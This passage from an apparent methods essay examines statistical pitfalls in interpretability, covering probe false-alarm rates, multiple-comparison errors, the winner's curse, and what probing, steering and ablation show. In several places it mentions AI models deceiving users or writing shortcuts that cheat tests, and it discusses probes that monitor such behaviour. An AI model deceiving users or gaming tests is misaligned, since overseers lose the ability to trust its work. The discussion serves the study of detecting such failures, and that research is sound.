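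Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces such results to a difference in aims. She distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistics to test a causal hypothesis, from predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new observations. Researchers judge an explanatory model by significance and the strength of the relationship, but they judge a predictive model by its errors on data that they didn't use to build it. In her view, significance plays "a minor or no role" in judging a predictive model, and leaving out a significant variable sometimes improves the predictions.

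The reason is that prediction error has three parts. For a numerical outcome and squared errors, the expected error is

variance of the outcome + (bias)² + variance of the estimate.

Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Adding a real but weak cause to the model reduces bias, but the researcher must estimate the cause's effect from the sample, and errors in that estimate can increase prediction error by more than the drop in bias reduces it. A simpler model that omits the cause can therefore predict better than the correct one.

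Even if the statistical model is correct and perfectly estimated, its predictions still have error because the outcome itself varies. When a failure is rare across samples of the same prompt, this part of the error comes from random sampling.

Shmueli gives an example from Netflix's competition to improve its film recommendations. One of the winning teams tried adding facts about each film, such as its director and actors, to a well-tuned system that already used viewers' ratings. The team was sure these facts explained some of what viewers liked, but adding them didn't make the system more accurate, presumably because the ratings already contained most of the same information.

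An explanation should still be tested on its predictions. Shmueli expects an explanatory model to show some accuracy on new data, though not the highest possible, and suggests comparing it with the best available predictive model. If a single feature has an AUROC of 0.575 and a probe trained on the full activations reaches 0.95, the activations contain a lot of information about the failure that the feature leaves out. If the best probe reaches only 0.58, the feature may be about as good a predictor as anything researchers can read at that point in the run.

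### False alarms on realistic traffic

Developers usually don't know the base rate of a failure in actual use, but they can measure how often a probe raises an alarm during that use. The best recent figures come from systems that detect misuse, meaning users' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. These systems look for harmful requests or exchanges rather than a model's own rare failures, but they have the same base-rate problem because nearly all users are harmless.

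*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. On live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version.

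This rate is far below the 1% false-alarm rate in the example, and it shows that a probe can be part of a system with very few false alarms. But it includes all flags, some of which may be correct. Calculating precision also requires knowing how many exchanges were really attacks. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is an attack, there are 100 attacks in a million exchanges, so at most 100 of the 500 flags (20%) could be correct. If 1 in 100,000 is an attack, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

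*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Professionals who defend computer systems make similar requests, so false alarms are hard to avoid. When the researchers chose the threshold for a flag, they gave the most weight to false alarms on unrelated harmless data, including real user traffic. They also tested false alarms separately on requests that look harmful but aren't, on conversations with several turns and on very long prompts. One earlier type of probe raised too many false alarms on long prompts, which a test on short prompts would not have revealed. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

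Harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones are a much harder test. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) matched 70 such requests with harmful counterparts. With thresholds carried over from other data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests. At another fixed threshold, they still blocked between 9 and 18 of the 70 (13% to 26%). Their low false-alarm rate on a standard benchmark had not carried over to these requests. Most users never ask anything so similar to a harmful request, so the 13% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic, and the paper doesn't present it as an estimate for that. But for a security professional who asks such questions every day, the false-alarm rate may be closer to 13% than to 0.05%.

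For probes that detect deception by the model itself, researchers more often report AUROC on test sets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes designed for particular kinds of deception did better than a general one. On one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. Despite this large improvement, the result is still far from what a monitor for a rare failure needs. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses followed bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses would catch only about 5% or 6% of deceptive ones. If 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive, about 1 flag in 180 would be correct.

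When the base rate is unknown, it makes sense to report precision for several possible values. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does this for a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of deceptive attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If 0.1% are attacks, only about 8% are correct, and raising that to 47.4% would require reducing wrongful interference to 0.1% of harmless interactions. The paper also suggests running checks only at important decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks are more common and a false alarm does less harm than the loss it might prevent. A developer could similarly run a cheating probe only after a model's tests have failed several times.

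### Poor predictors that matter, and good ones that are only symptoms

A feature with a precision of 0.4% can still be worth knowing about. It divides the runs into a group that fails 4 times in 1,000 and a group that fails less than once in 1,000, and a developer with time to read a few thousand transcripts should choose them from the first group. Cook's *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* makes a related objection to judging medical markers by AUROC alone. A marker with an odds ratio of 3 may barely change the AUROC, but doctors also need accurate estimates of a patient's future risk.

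The feature might also be a cause of failures. If lowering it brought the failure rate in the 50,150 active runs down to the rate in the others, those runs would contain about 42 failures instead of 200. This would prevent about 158 of the 1,000 failures, or 16%, even though the feature is nearly useless as an alarm. Epidemiologists call this share the population attributable risk, and *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* considers it alongside a marker's value for diagnosis. The counts don't show whether lowering the feature would have this effect.

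Even accurate prediction wouldn't show that a probe explains a failure. A probe that reads the model's activations while the model is writing the last line of a shortcut that cheats the tests could have very high recall and few false alarms, because the cheating is already in the text and the probe only has to recognise it. Shmueli argues that a predictor must be available when the prediction is made. For example, you can't use the barrel to predict a wine's quality while the grapes are still on the vine. A probe that works only on the last line detects cheating well, but it gives little warning and probably detects a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

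A probe can even succeed on a model that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could tell positive from negative better than chance. The untrained network could not judge reviews, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and the probe could use that.

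A feature that reliably accompanies failures can be used to detect them, but changing it will prevent failures only if it helps cause them. *Developing clinical prediction models* makes the same point about risk factors that doctors might try to change. Even a feature that does extremely well on every measure of prediction may not be a cause. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that was active in 42 of 61 failures and only 3 of 239 successes, but removing it did not restore the model's accuracy.

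## How can a search through thousands of features find the wrong culprit?

Suppose a model has failed ten times, and a researcher searches an SAE dictionary of 24,576 features for those that were active in the ten failures. Suppose also that no feature is related to the failure, and that each is active in 5% of runs, independently of the others. The probability that a particular feature is active in at least four of the ten failures is only about 0.001, but with 24,576 features, about 25 will be active that often by chance. Each will look at least eight times as common in failures as in ordinary runs, and each has a label, so the researcher will probably find a few that seem to explain what went wrong.

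With a dictionary of 16 million features, like the one for GPT-4, more than 16,000 would appear linked to the failure by chance. Real features also aren't independent. This doesn't change the expected number of chance matches, but features that tend to be active together will also match the failure together. A researcher who finds five related features at the top of the list may count them as five pieces of evidence when they are worth little more than one.

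### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24,576 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.000002, which keeps the probability that any unrelated feature passes to at most 5%. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24,576, the next smallest with 0.05/24,575 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

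With only ten failures, a feature in the example would have to be active in seven of them to pass a Bonferroni correction. A feature that really is active in 40% of failures would pass only about 5% of the time. With 100 failures, it would need to be active in 19, which it almost always would be. So when failures are rare, a researcher who corrects properly will often find no features, and skipping the correction will turn up many that match the failures only by chance.

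Another method is to shuffle at random which runs count as failures, repeat the whole search, and record the best feature's score. Doing this 1,000 times shows how high the best score tends to be when no feature is related to failure. Shuffling accounts for correlations between features, and it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again.

A few false positives do little harm if the researcher only wants a shortlist for further experiments. The researcher can then limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with "knockoffs". The method gives each feature an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. It then selects only the features that predict the outcome clearly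 better than their counterparts. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of the small model Pythia-70M on positive and negative film reviews. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, of which about 13 could be false positives.

A feature can miss the cut because its effect is small, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features carry no relevant information doesn't follow. The 10% limit also depends on a good model of how the features vary. Enkhbayar modelled them with bell curves, although SAE features are zero most of the time.

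The best-known example of what happens without correcting for the number of tests comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues named their interpretability paper after this salmon.

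### Why the winner's effect is overstated

Even when the search finds a feature with a real connection to the failure, the connection usually looks stronger than it is. Suppose a feature is active in 20% of all failures. In a sample of ten failures, it will be active in at least four about 12% of the time, and in those samples it is active in 43% of the failures on average. A researcher who reports only features active in at least four of the ten will therefore report this one as about twice as common in failures as it really is. This is often called the winner's curse.

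The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of runs and measure its effect on another. Each of the 25 lucky features has an AUROC of at least 0.675 on the ten failures used to find it, but 0.5 on new ones. Méloux and colleagues mention that neuroscientists who used the same data for selection and measurement greatly overestimated correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

Cross-validation (repeatedly training a predictor on part of the data and testing it on the rest) helps only if the researcher also chooses the features again each time, using only the training part. If the researcher chooses them once from all the data, the test data influences the choice.

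### The GPT-2 "keys" audit

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found their GPT-2 feature through this kind of search and then examined the result unusually thoroughly. They gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 300 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A program generated the prompts from 29 first names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. The model named the right person in 239 cases and failed in 61.

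For every prompt, the researchers recorded the values of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 of the model's 12 layers, averaged over the last three tokens. After a Holm correction, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes, and 105 had an absolute Cohen's *d* above 0.8. The top feature had a *d* of 2.93, averaging 10.28 in failures and 0.18 in successes. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

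The task was about who gave what to whom and had nothing to do with encryption, but one of its eight objects was "the keys". The feature was active on prompts with that object and barely active on the others. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255.

The feature accompanies failure because the word "keys" activates it and the same word accompanies failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they first thought the word made the model represent encryption, which then interfered with the task. Correcting for multiple tests could not have ruled out this interpretation, because the association between the feature and failure wasn't due to chance.

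Many of the other 145 significant features probably respond to the same prompts. When the researchers left out the "keys" prompts, only five features were still significant, and the largest *d* was about 1.4. Part of this drop is due to the smaller number of failures, 19 instead of 61. Those 19, almost a third of the total, have no explanation yet.

### What the three controls show

In the first control, the researchers ablated the top feature by removing its contribution at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two). If removing the feature had repaired the failures, accuracy would have risen towards the 92.5% on the other prompts, or about 42 correct answers. A test with 45 prompts is large enough to detect that increase.

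This rules out the simplest explanation but leaves others open, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge. The word may disrupt the task before layer 8, in which case removing the feature there is too late. Or several features may carry the same information, so removing one makes no difference. The next nine features on the list had a *d* between 2.66 and 2.90, almost as high as the first, and nobody removed them all together.

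The researchers also say the result shows that the feature is not a "sufficient cause", but removing a feature can't show this. To test that, they would have had to increase the feature's activation on prompts about a book or a ball and see whether GPT-2 then named the wrong person.

The second control was a classifier trained to predict failure from the 768 numbers of the raw activation, without the SAE. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the top 100 features and 0.839 for the top feature alone. So the SAE didn't improve prediction. But this is little evidence about causes, because the SAE computes its features from those same 768 numbers. Even if one feature caused every failure, a classifier could predict the failures about as well from the raw activation.

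A rule that ignores the model's activations and predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would catch 42 of 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of 239 successes, for an AUROC of 0.838. The feature's AUROC is 0.839, so it predicts failure practically no better than the word itself.

The third control repeated the search with newly generated prompts. In five runs, including the original, the failure rate on "keys" prompts was always between 75% and 93%. The cryptographic feature ranked first only in the original run. The feature that had originally ranked second came first in two of the other runs, and those that had ranked third and fifth came first in one each. With so many near-ties, small differences between samples of prompts decide which feature ranks first, and therefore which label appears in the explanation. All five runs used the same model and SAE, so they don't show how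 much the list would change with a different SAE.

The scores for the top features are also probably a little too high, because the researchers apparently ranked the features on all 300 prompts before cross-validating on the same prompts. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, since the top 100 features still didn't beat the raw activations, even with that unfair advantage.

The audit supports the claim that changing the object in the prompt to "the keys" makes GPT-2 small fail much more often on this task. It doesn't show how the word has this effect inside the model.

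The failure wasn't rare either. It occurred in 61 of 300 prompts (20%), because the researchers chose a task with many failures so that they would have enough to analyse. If a failure happened once in 1,000 runs, 300 prompts would probably contain no examples. If "the keys" had appeared in only 1 prompt in 1,000, collecting 45 such prompts would have taken about 45,000. Someone with only four or five failures would have found it much harder to see that they all shared a word, and much easier to believe the label.

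### A high rank and a large effect

The top feature in the audit was very strongly associated with the failure, but removing it had no measurable benefit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why ranking features by association can't in general predict the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in some directions, but an intervention can push them in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts. Two models could therefore give the same output on every prompt and have the same feature ranking, but react differently when someone changes a feature.

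In one example from Guo and colleagues, Google's model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first for this kind of task hardly changed the probability, but removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

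The main results come from four combinations of model and SAE. Features were chosen on 7,063 prompts and the effects of interventions were measured on 1,755 others, which avoids the winner's curse. When removing a feature had any effect, a linear probe correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in only 17% to 35% of cases, worse than a coin toss, presumably in part because the probe often predicts no change. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the activations, were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

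### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

Some of what a search finds would be there in any network of the same design, trained or not. The untrained BERT whose activations predicted whether a film review was positive is an example. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies).

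They tried this with 20 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model recognised positive reviews better than chance, but their advantage over the random copies was not significant on any layer. On a second task, recognising parts of speech, the advantage was significant in the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is non-significant if even one random copy does as well as the trained model. The test may therefore have missed some real differences.

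In the GPT-2 audit, this comparison would probably have shown that predicting the failures required nothing the model had learned. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights can't do the task, but its activations would still differ between "the keys" and "a book", and those differences would probably have predicted the trained model's failures quite well.

A feature can have a convincing label even if training didn't produce it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights and had a language model label the features. They then tested whether the language model could use a label to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active. In many cases, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The labels were accurate, but the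 features were simple and mostly responded to one word or a few. Features in trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers, unlike those in random models.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also compares SAEs from a trained model with SAEs from a random model. The trained model's SAEs do much better on most tests that use known categories, but only slightly better on automatic label scores. So a high label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and other tests can provide stronger evidence.

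### Features that respond to words

In the audit, a feature with an abstract label responded to a word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for this problem in features that are supposed to represent reasoning. They used the same kind of search, comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text and taking the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. Then they inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't react to this, because adding "wait" or "therefore" to a random passage doesn't turn it into reasoning.

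Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting effects as small as *d* = 0.2. Between 23% and 66% showed large effects, with *d* above 0.8. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by whichever worked best, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high. Even so, in most of these settings, inserting a few words had a large effect on at least a third of the best candidates.

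For features that passed this test, a language model guessed what each one responded to. It then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and rephrased reasoning in ways that should leave the feature inactive. It succeeded often enough that the researchers accepted none of the 248 features they examined as a genuine reasoning feature. But their standard was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature that follows reasoning fairly well but imperfectly could easily fail. The researchers acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

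They also suggest why SAEs might favour words. SAE training penalises active features. In a simplified version, the SAE subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.3, from the size of every component and sets anything smaller to zero. If reasoning always comes with the same word, the word may contribute one component of size 1, which shrinks to 0.7. The reasoning itself takes a different form each time, so its contribution may be spread over 100 components of size 0.1. The total strength is the same (100 × 0.1² = 1), but the SAE sets all 100 components to zero. Actual SAE training is more complicated, so this is a reason to expect the problem, not proof that it occurs.

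Researchers can apply the same test to a feature that supposedly explains a failure. If failing transcripts contain "unfortunately" more often than successful ones, a search may well find a feature for that word, perhaps with a label like "despair". Inserting the word into transcripts of successful runs would show whether the word alone activates the feature.

### When the dictionary has no entry for the cause

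A search always returns a top feature, even if the dictionary has no feature for whatever caused the failure. The top feature may then represent a broader concept. For example, a model might fail when it recognises that a test is impossible to pass. If no feature represents that recognition, the search might rank a feature for error messages in general first.

A search is most likely to find the wrong culprit when the concept is rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active in 6% of samples and others in only a few per million. They then trained four types of SAE to recover the features. Although all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among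 the most frequent, since learning a feature that is rarely active does little to reduce an SAE's training loss.

Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, and the fourth type did much better, which shows that SAE design matters. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training SAEs to represent the rare concepts of a particular field. This could help when researchers already know roughly where to look, but they often won't when a failure is unexpected.

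A rare feature that is in the dictionary can also be removed before the search begins. Enkhbayar had to reduce 32,768 features to 512 to make the calculation possible, and kept those with the highest average activation. He notes that this may discard rare but important features. If a feature is active only in a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, its average activation will be close to zero, and it will almost certainly be discarded.

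### Averages that hide the rare slice

Averaging a feature's values over a response can also hide a brief high value. If a feature has a value of 10 on one token of a 1,000-token response and zero on the rest, its average is 0.01. Ma and colleagues avoided this by taking the highest value instead. But high values are more likely to occur in longer texts, so if failing runs tend to be longer, many unrelated features will seem to accompany failure.

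Averaging over prompts can make a feature's role look more general than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for the same name-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. Experiments on the whole dataset supported this, but the feature was involved only when the sentence named the giver first. The note also describes steering experiments in which the average effect grew smoothly with steering strength, although steering had the opposite effect on a considerable share of examples. The note recommends reporting how much the effect varies between examples as well as the average.

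A rare failure is an extreme case, because it hardly affects the average at all. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, illustrates this. The researcher first states which parts of the computation matter. The method then replaces the activations of the other parts with activations from other inputs, and checks whether the model's average loss (a measure of its error) stays the same. The usual score is

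share of loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) ÷ (original loss − random loss),

where the random loss is what results from shuffling the right answers among the inputs. The average was a deliberate choice, since an explanation would otherwise have to account for every random fluctuation in the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 999 runs and a loss of 5 on one failing run, so its average loss is 0.1049, and let the random loss be 3. Suppose also that a proposed explanation leaves out whatever causes the failure, so the scrubbed model has a loss of 0.1 on all 1,000 runs. The explanation's score is (0.1 − 3) ÷ (0.1049 − 3), or 100.2%, so it would appear to explain the model's behaviour perfectly even though it misses the failure completely. The score on the failing run alone, with the same random loss, is −145%.

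## What do probing, steering and ablation prove?

Researchers usually test a candidate feature by probing, steering or ablation. Neither an accurate probe nor successful steering shows that the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes, which is what most readers take "explains" to mean. Ablation comes closer to showing this, but a feature can fail an ablation test and still matter, or pass it for the wrong reasons.

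### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the model. For example, it may memorise which words go with which answers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model can't have learned anything about these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe for parts of speech is right 95% of the time and the same kind of probe is right about arbitrary labels 90% of the time, memorising could explain most of the first probe's accuracy.

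A good result on a control task suggests that a property is easy to read from the activations, but the model may not use it. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property. They removed the information that a probe reads and measured how much worse the model then performed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the property matters for the model's task. Later researchers added that the removal should take out all of the property and nothing else, which is hard to guarantee.

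Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which features lie behind a probe and whether the model uses the same ones. They gave Google's model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer wrongly, and had it reply "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Since an SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, the probe's score is roughly a sum too:

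probe score ≈ sum over all features of (feature's value) × (*w* · *d*),

where *w* is the probe's direction, *d* is the feature's direction, and *w* · *d* measures how closely the two align.

The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features twice, first by the absolute value of this alignment and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the model is most sensitive to.

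They then ablated different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| To reproduce the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the top of both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
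| Strongest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The top row shows that a probe can still help find influential features if we also consider how active each feature is. A feature can align perfectly with the probe and have no effect because it is nearly always zero.

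Tiwari and colleagues also report that ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones. But the 27% comes from ablating 54 shared features, while the other two figures appear to come from sets of 16. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers. The researchers also ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated 28 of them on the other half. In that test, ablating shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. So probe-only features also influence the model's answers, but less than shared features do.

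In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips didn't make the model more truthful. It gave the wrong answers it had been told to give slightly more often. Tiwari and colleagues consider the one-sidedness of the flips a sign that the features are causal, but the comparison between feature sets is better evidence. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so if 90 answers had flipped at random, about 80 would have gone from "True" to "False" anyway.

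### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering experiments can produce much larger effects than these. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied a common failure, models inventing answers about things they don't know. They asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

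They then compared how often each SAE feature was active on known and unknown names. They kept the features that best separated the two groups in the category where each feature did worst, so a feature that detected only obscure films would not qualify. One feature was active on unknown names, such as the invented film "20 Angry Men", and another on known names, such as "12 Angry Men".

Next, they steered the chat version of the model by adding the "unknown entity" feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. The model then declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "known entity" feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. They also found a plausible mechanism. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the model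 that normally retrieve facts about it.

But the steering was very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the feature has the same effect within its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention, counting any response without a real answer, rose from 33% to 79%.

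They then took 400 new questions and set the feature to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. Without any change, the feature's typical value there was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7.

| Value of the "unknown entity" feature | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 148 of 400 (37.0%) |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |
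| 117.8, the value that the original steering reached | 196 of 400 (49.0%) |

The natural value raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised it by 12 points.

With the token and the questions held fixed, the comparison is between 1.5 and 12 points. Comparing 1.5 with the 46 points from the original steering would be misleading, because that experiment changed several tokens and used different questions. Much of the gap between 12 and 46 points probably comes from steering more tokens. Still, at this token the feature has a clear effect only when steering raises it to nearly four times its highest natural value.

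A direction for refusing instructions served as a positive control. Setting it to a natural value in the same model raised refusals by 29 points, so a change within the natural range can have a large effect when the direction matters. However, the "unknown entity" feature may have had a small effect because these questions were all about unknown entities. It was probably already active on many of them, so raising it further may have added nothing. A better test is to take a question about a known entity and set the feature to the value it has on an unknown one.

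### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li call this test installation. They match each question about a known entity, *c*₀, with a question of the same type about an unknown entity, *c*₁. The feature's natural values on these questions are *z*₀ and *z*₁. *Y*(*c*, *z*) is 1 if the model abstains on question *c* when the feature has the value *z*, and 0 if it answers.

The natural contrast is the difference in behaviour that the feature is supposed to explain:

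natural contrast = average of [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)].

Installation copies *z*₁ into the run on *c*₀. The fraction of the contrast that it reproduces is

installation = average of [*Y*(*c*₀, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *z*₀)] ÷ natural contrast.

Che and Li call this the sufficiency strength. A strength of 1 means that changing this one value makes the model abstain on known entities as often as it does on unknown ones.

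Removal copies *z*₀ into the run on *c*₁:

removal = average of [*Y*(*c*₁, *z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *z*₀)] ÷ natural contrast.

Downstream rescue tests use in another way. The researcher makes a change in an earlier layer of the run on *c*₁ that alters both the feature and the behaviour. Then, with this change still in place, the researcher restores the feature to *z*₁ in a later layer. If the earlier change affected the behaviour mainly through the feature, most of the original behaviour should come back:

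rescue = (behaviour after restoring − behaviour after the earlier change) ÷ (original behaviour − behaviour after the earlier change).

The use strength is the larger of the removal and rescue fractions.

Che and Li tested the "unknown entity" feature on 148 pairs of questions. The model abstained on 45 of the known entities and 86 of the unknown ones, a natural contrast of 41 questions. Installing the feature changed 13 answers about known entities to abstentions and 8 abstentions to answers, for a net change of 5, or 0.12 of the natural contrast. Removing it led to a net change of 3, or 0.07.

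Neither result is clearly different from zero. The interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might carry none of the contrast or up to about a third of it. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the feature carries most of the contrast, although a reader of the steering results might have expected it to.

A second experiment used 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a game, because a model may know something better by one name than by another. Using the common name instead of the rare one raised average accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire activation from the run with the common name into the run with the rare one raised it by 10.6 points. But copying only the value of the "known entity" feature changed it by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The information that made the difference was therefore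 in the activation at that point, but not in this feature.

The same tests can also give a strong positive result. Che and Li took 147 SAE features that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They measured this preference as the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's. The difference averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones, a gap of about 7.32. When they set the features to their singular-noun values after a plural noun, the difference rose to 3.71, closing 95% of the gap.

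The table compares the features and directions that Che and Li tested. Each known–unknown direction is the average activation on unknown entities minus the average on known ones, not an SAE feature.

| | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known entity" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
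| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The test was easier for the agreement features than for the others. The researchers changed 147 features rather than one, and did so in all six layers of the model, including the last, where little computation remains before the output. The result shows that the method can detect features that a model uses, but not that a single feature often scores this high.

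The scores also depend on how the researcher writes the new values into the activation. Che and Li tried a second procedure that matched the requested values of the agreement features far more closely, but the installation score dropped from 0.95 to 0.80 and the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. The scores differ because the two procedures change the rest of the activation differently, and later layers take the whole activation as input, not the SAE's description of it.

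### When sufficiency and use come apart

In Llama, setting the direction to its value for an unknown entity raised abstentions on 400 questions about known entities from 120 to 280, close to the 299 abstentions on questions about unknown entities. Removing that value from the questions about unknown entities lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. The direction is therefore almost sufficient for abstention but largely unnecessary for it.

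In Gemma, removing the direction lowered abstention from 86 of 148 questions to 61, while installing it raised abstention only from 45 to 56. Abstention here depends on the direction, but the direction alone isn't enough to produce most of it.

Che and Li point to a general reason why such tests can disagree. If several parts of a model carry the same information, any one of them may be enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one doesn't stop it. This could be what happens in Llama. In Gemma, several parts may have to act together, so that removing one stops the behaviour but installing one has little effect. Other explanations are possible, since each experiment changed a single token at a single layer.

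For a rare failure, removal means giving failing runs the feature's value from matched successful runs, and installation means the reverse. Removal matters more to a developer who wants to prevent the failure, because a feature like Llama's would have a large effect when installed but prevent almost no failures when removed.

Measuring what fraction of the contrast a feature accounts for would also take many more runs. For a feature that raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the natural contrast is only 1.9 percentage points. In 148 pairs, we would expect about three failures in one group and probably none in the other, which is far too few to estimate that fraction. Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by using prompts that produce the failure more often, but the result then applies to those prompts.

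### Why a failed ablation doesn't rule a feature out

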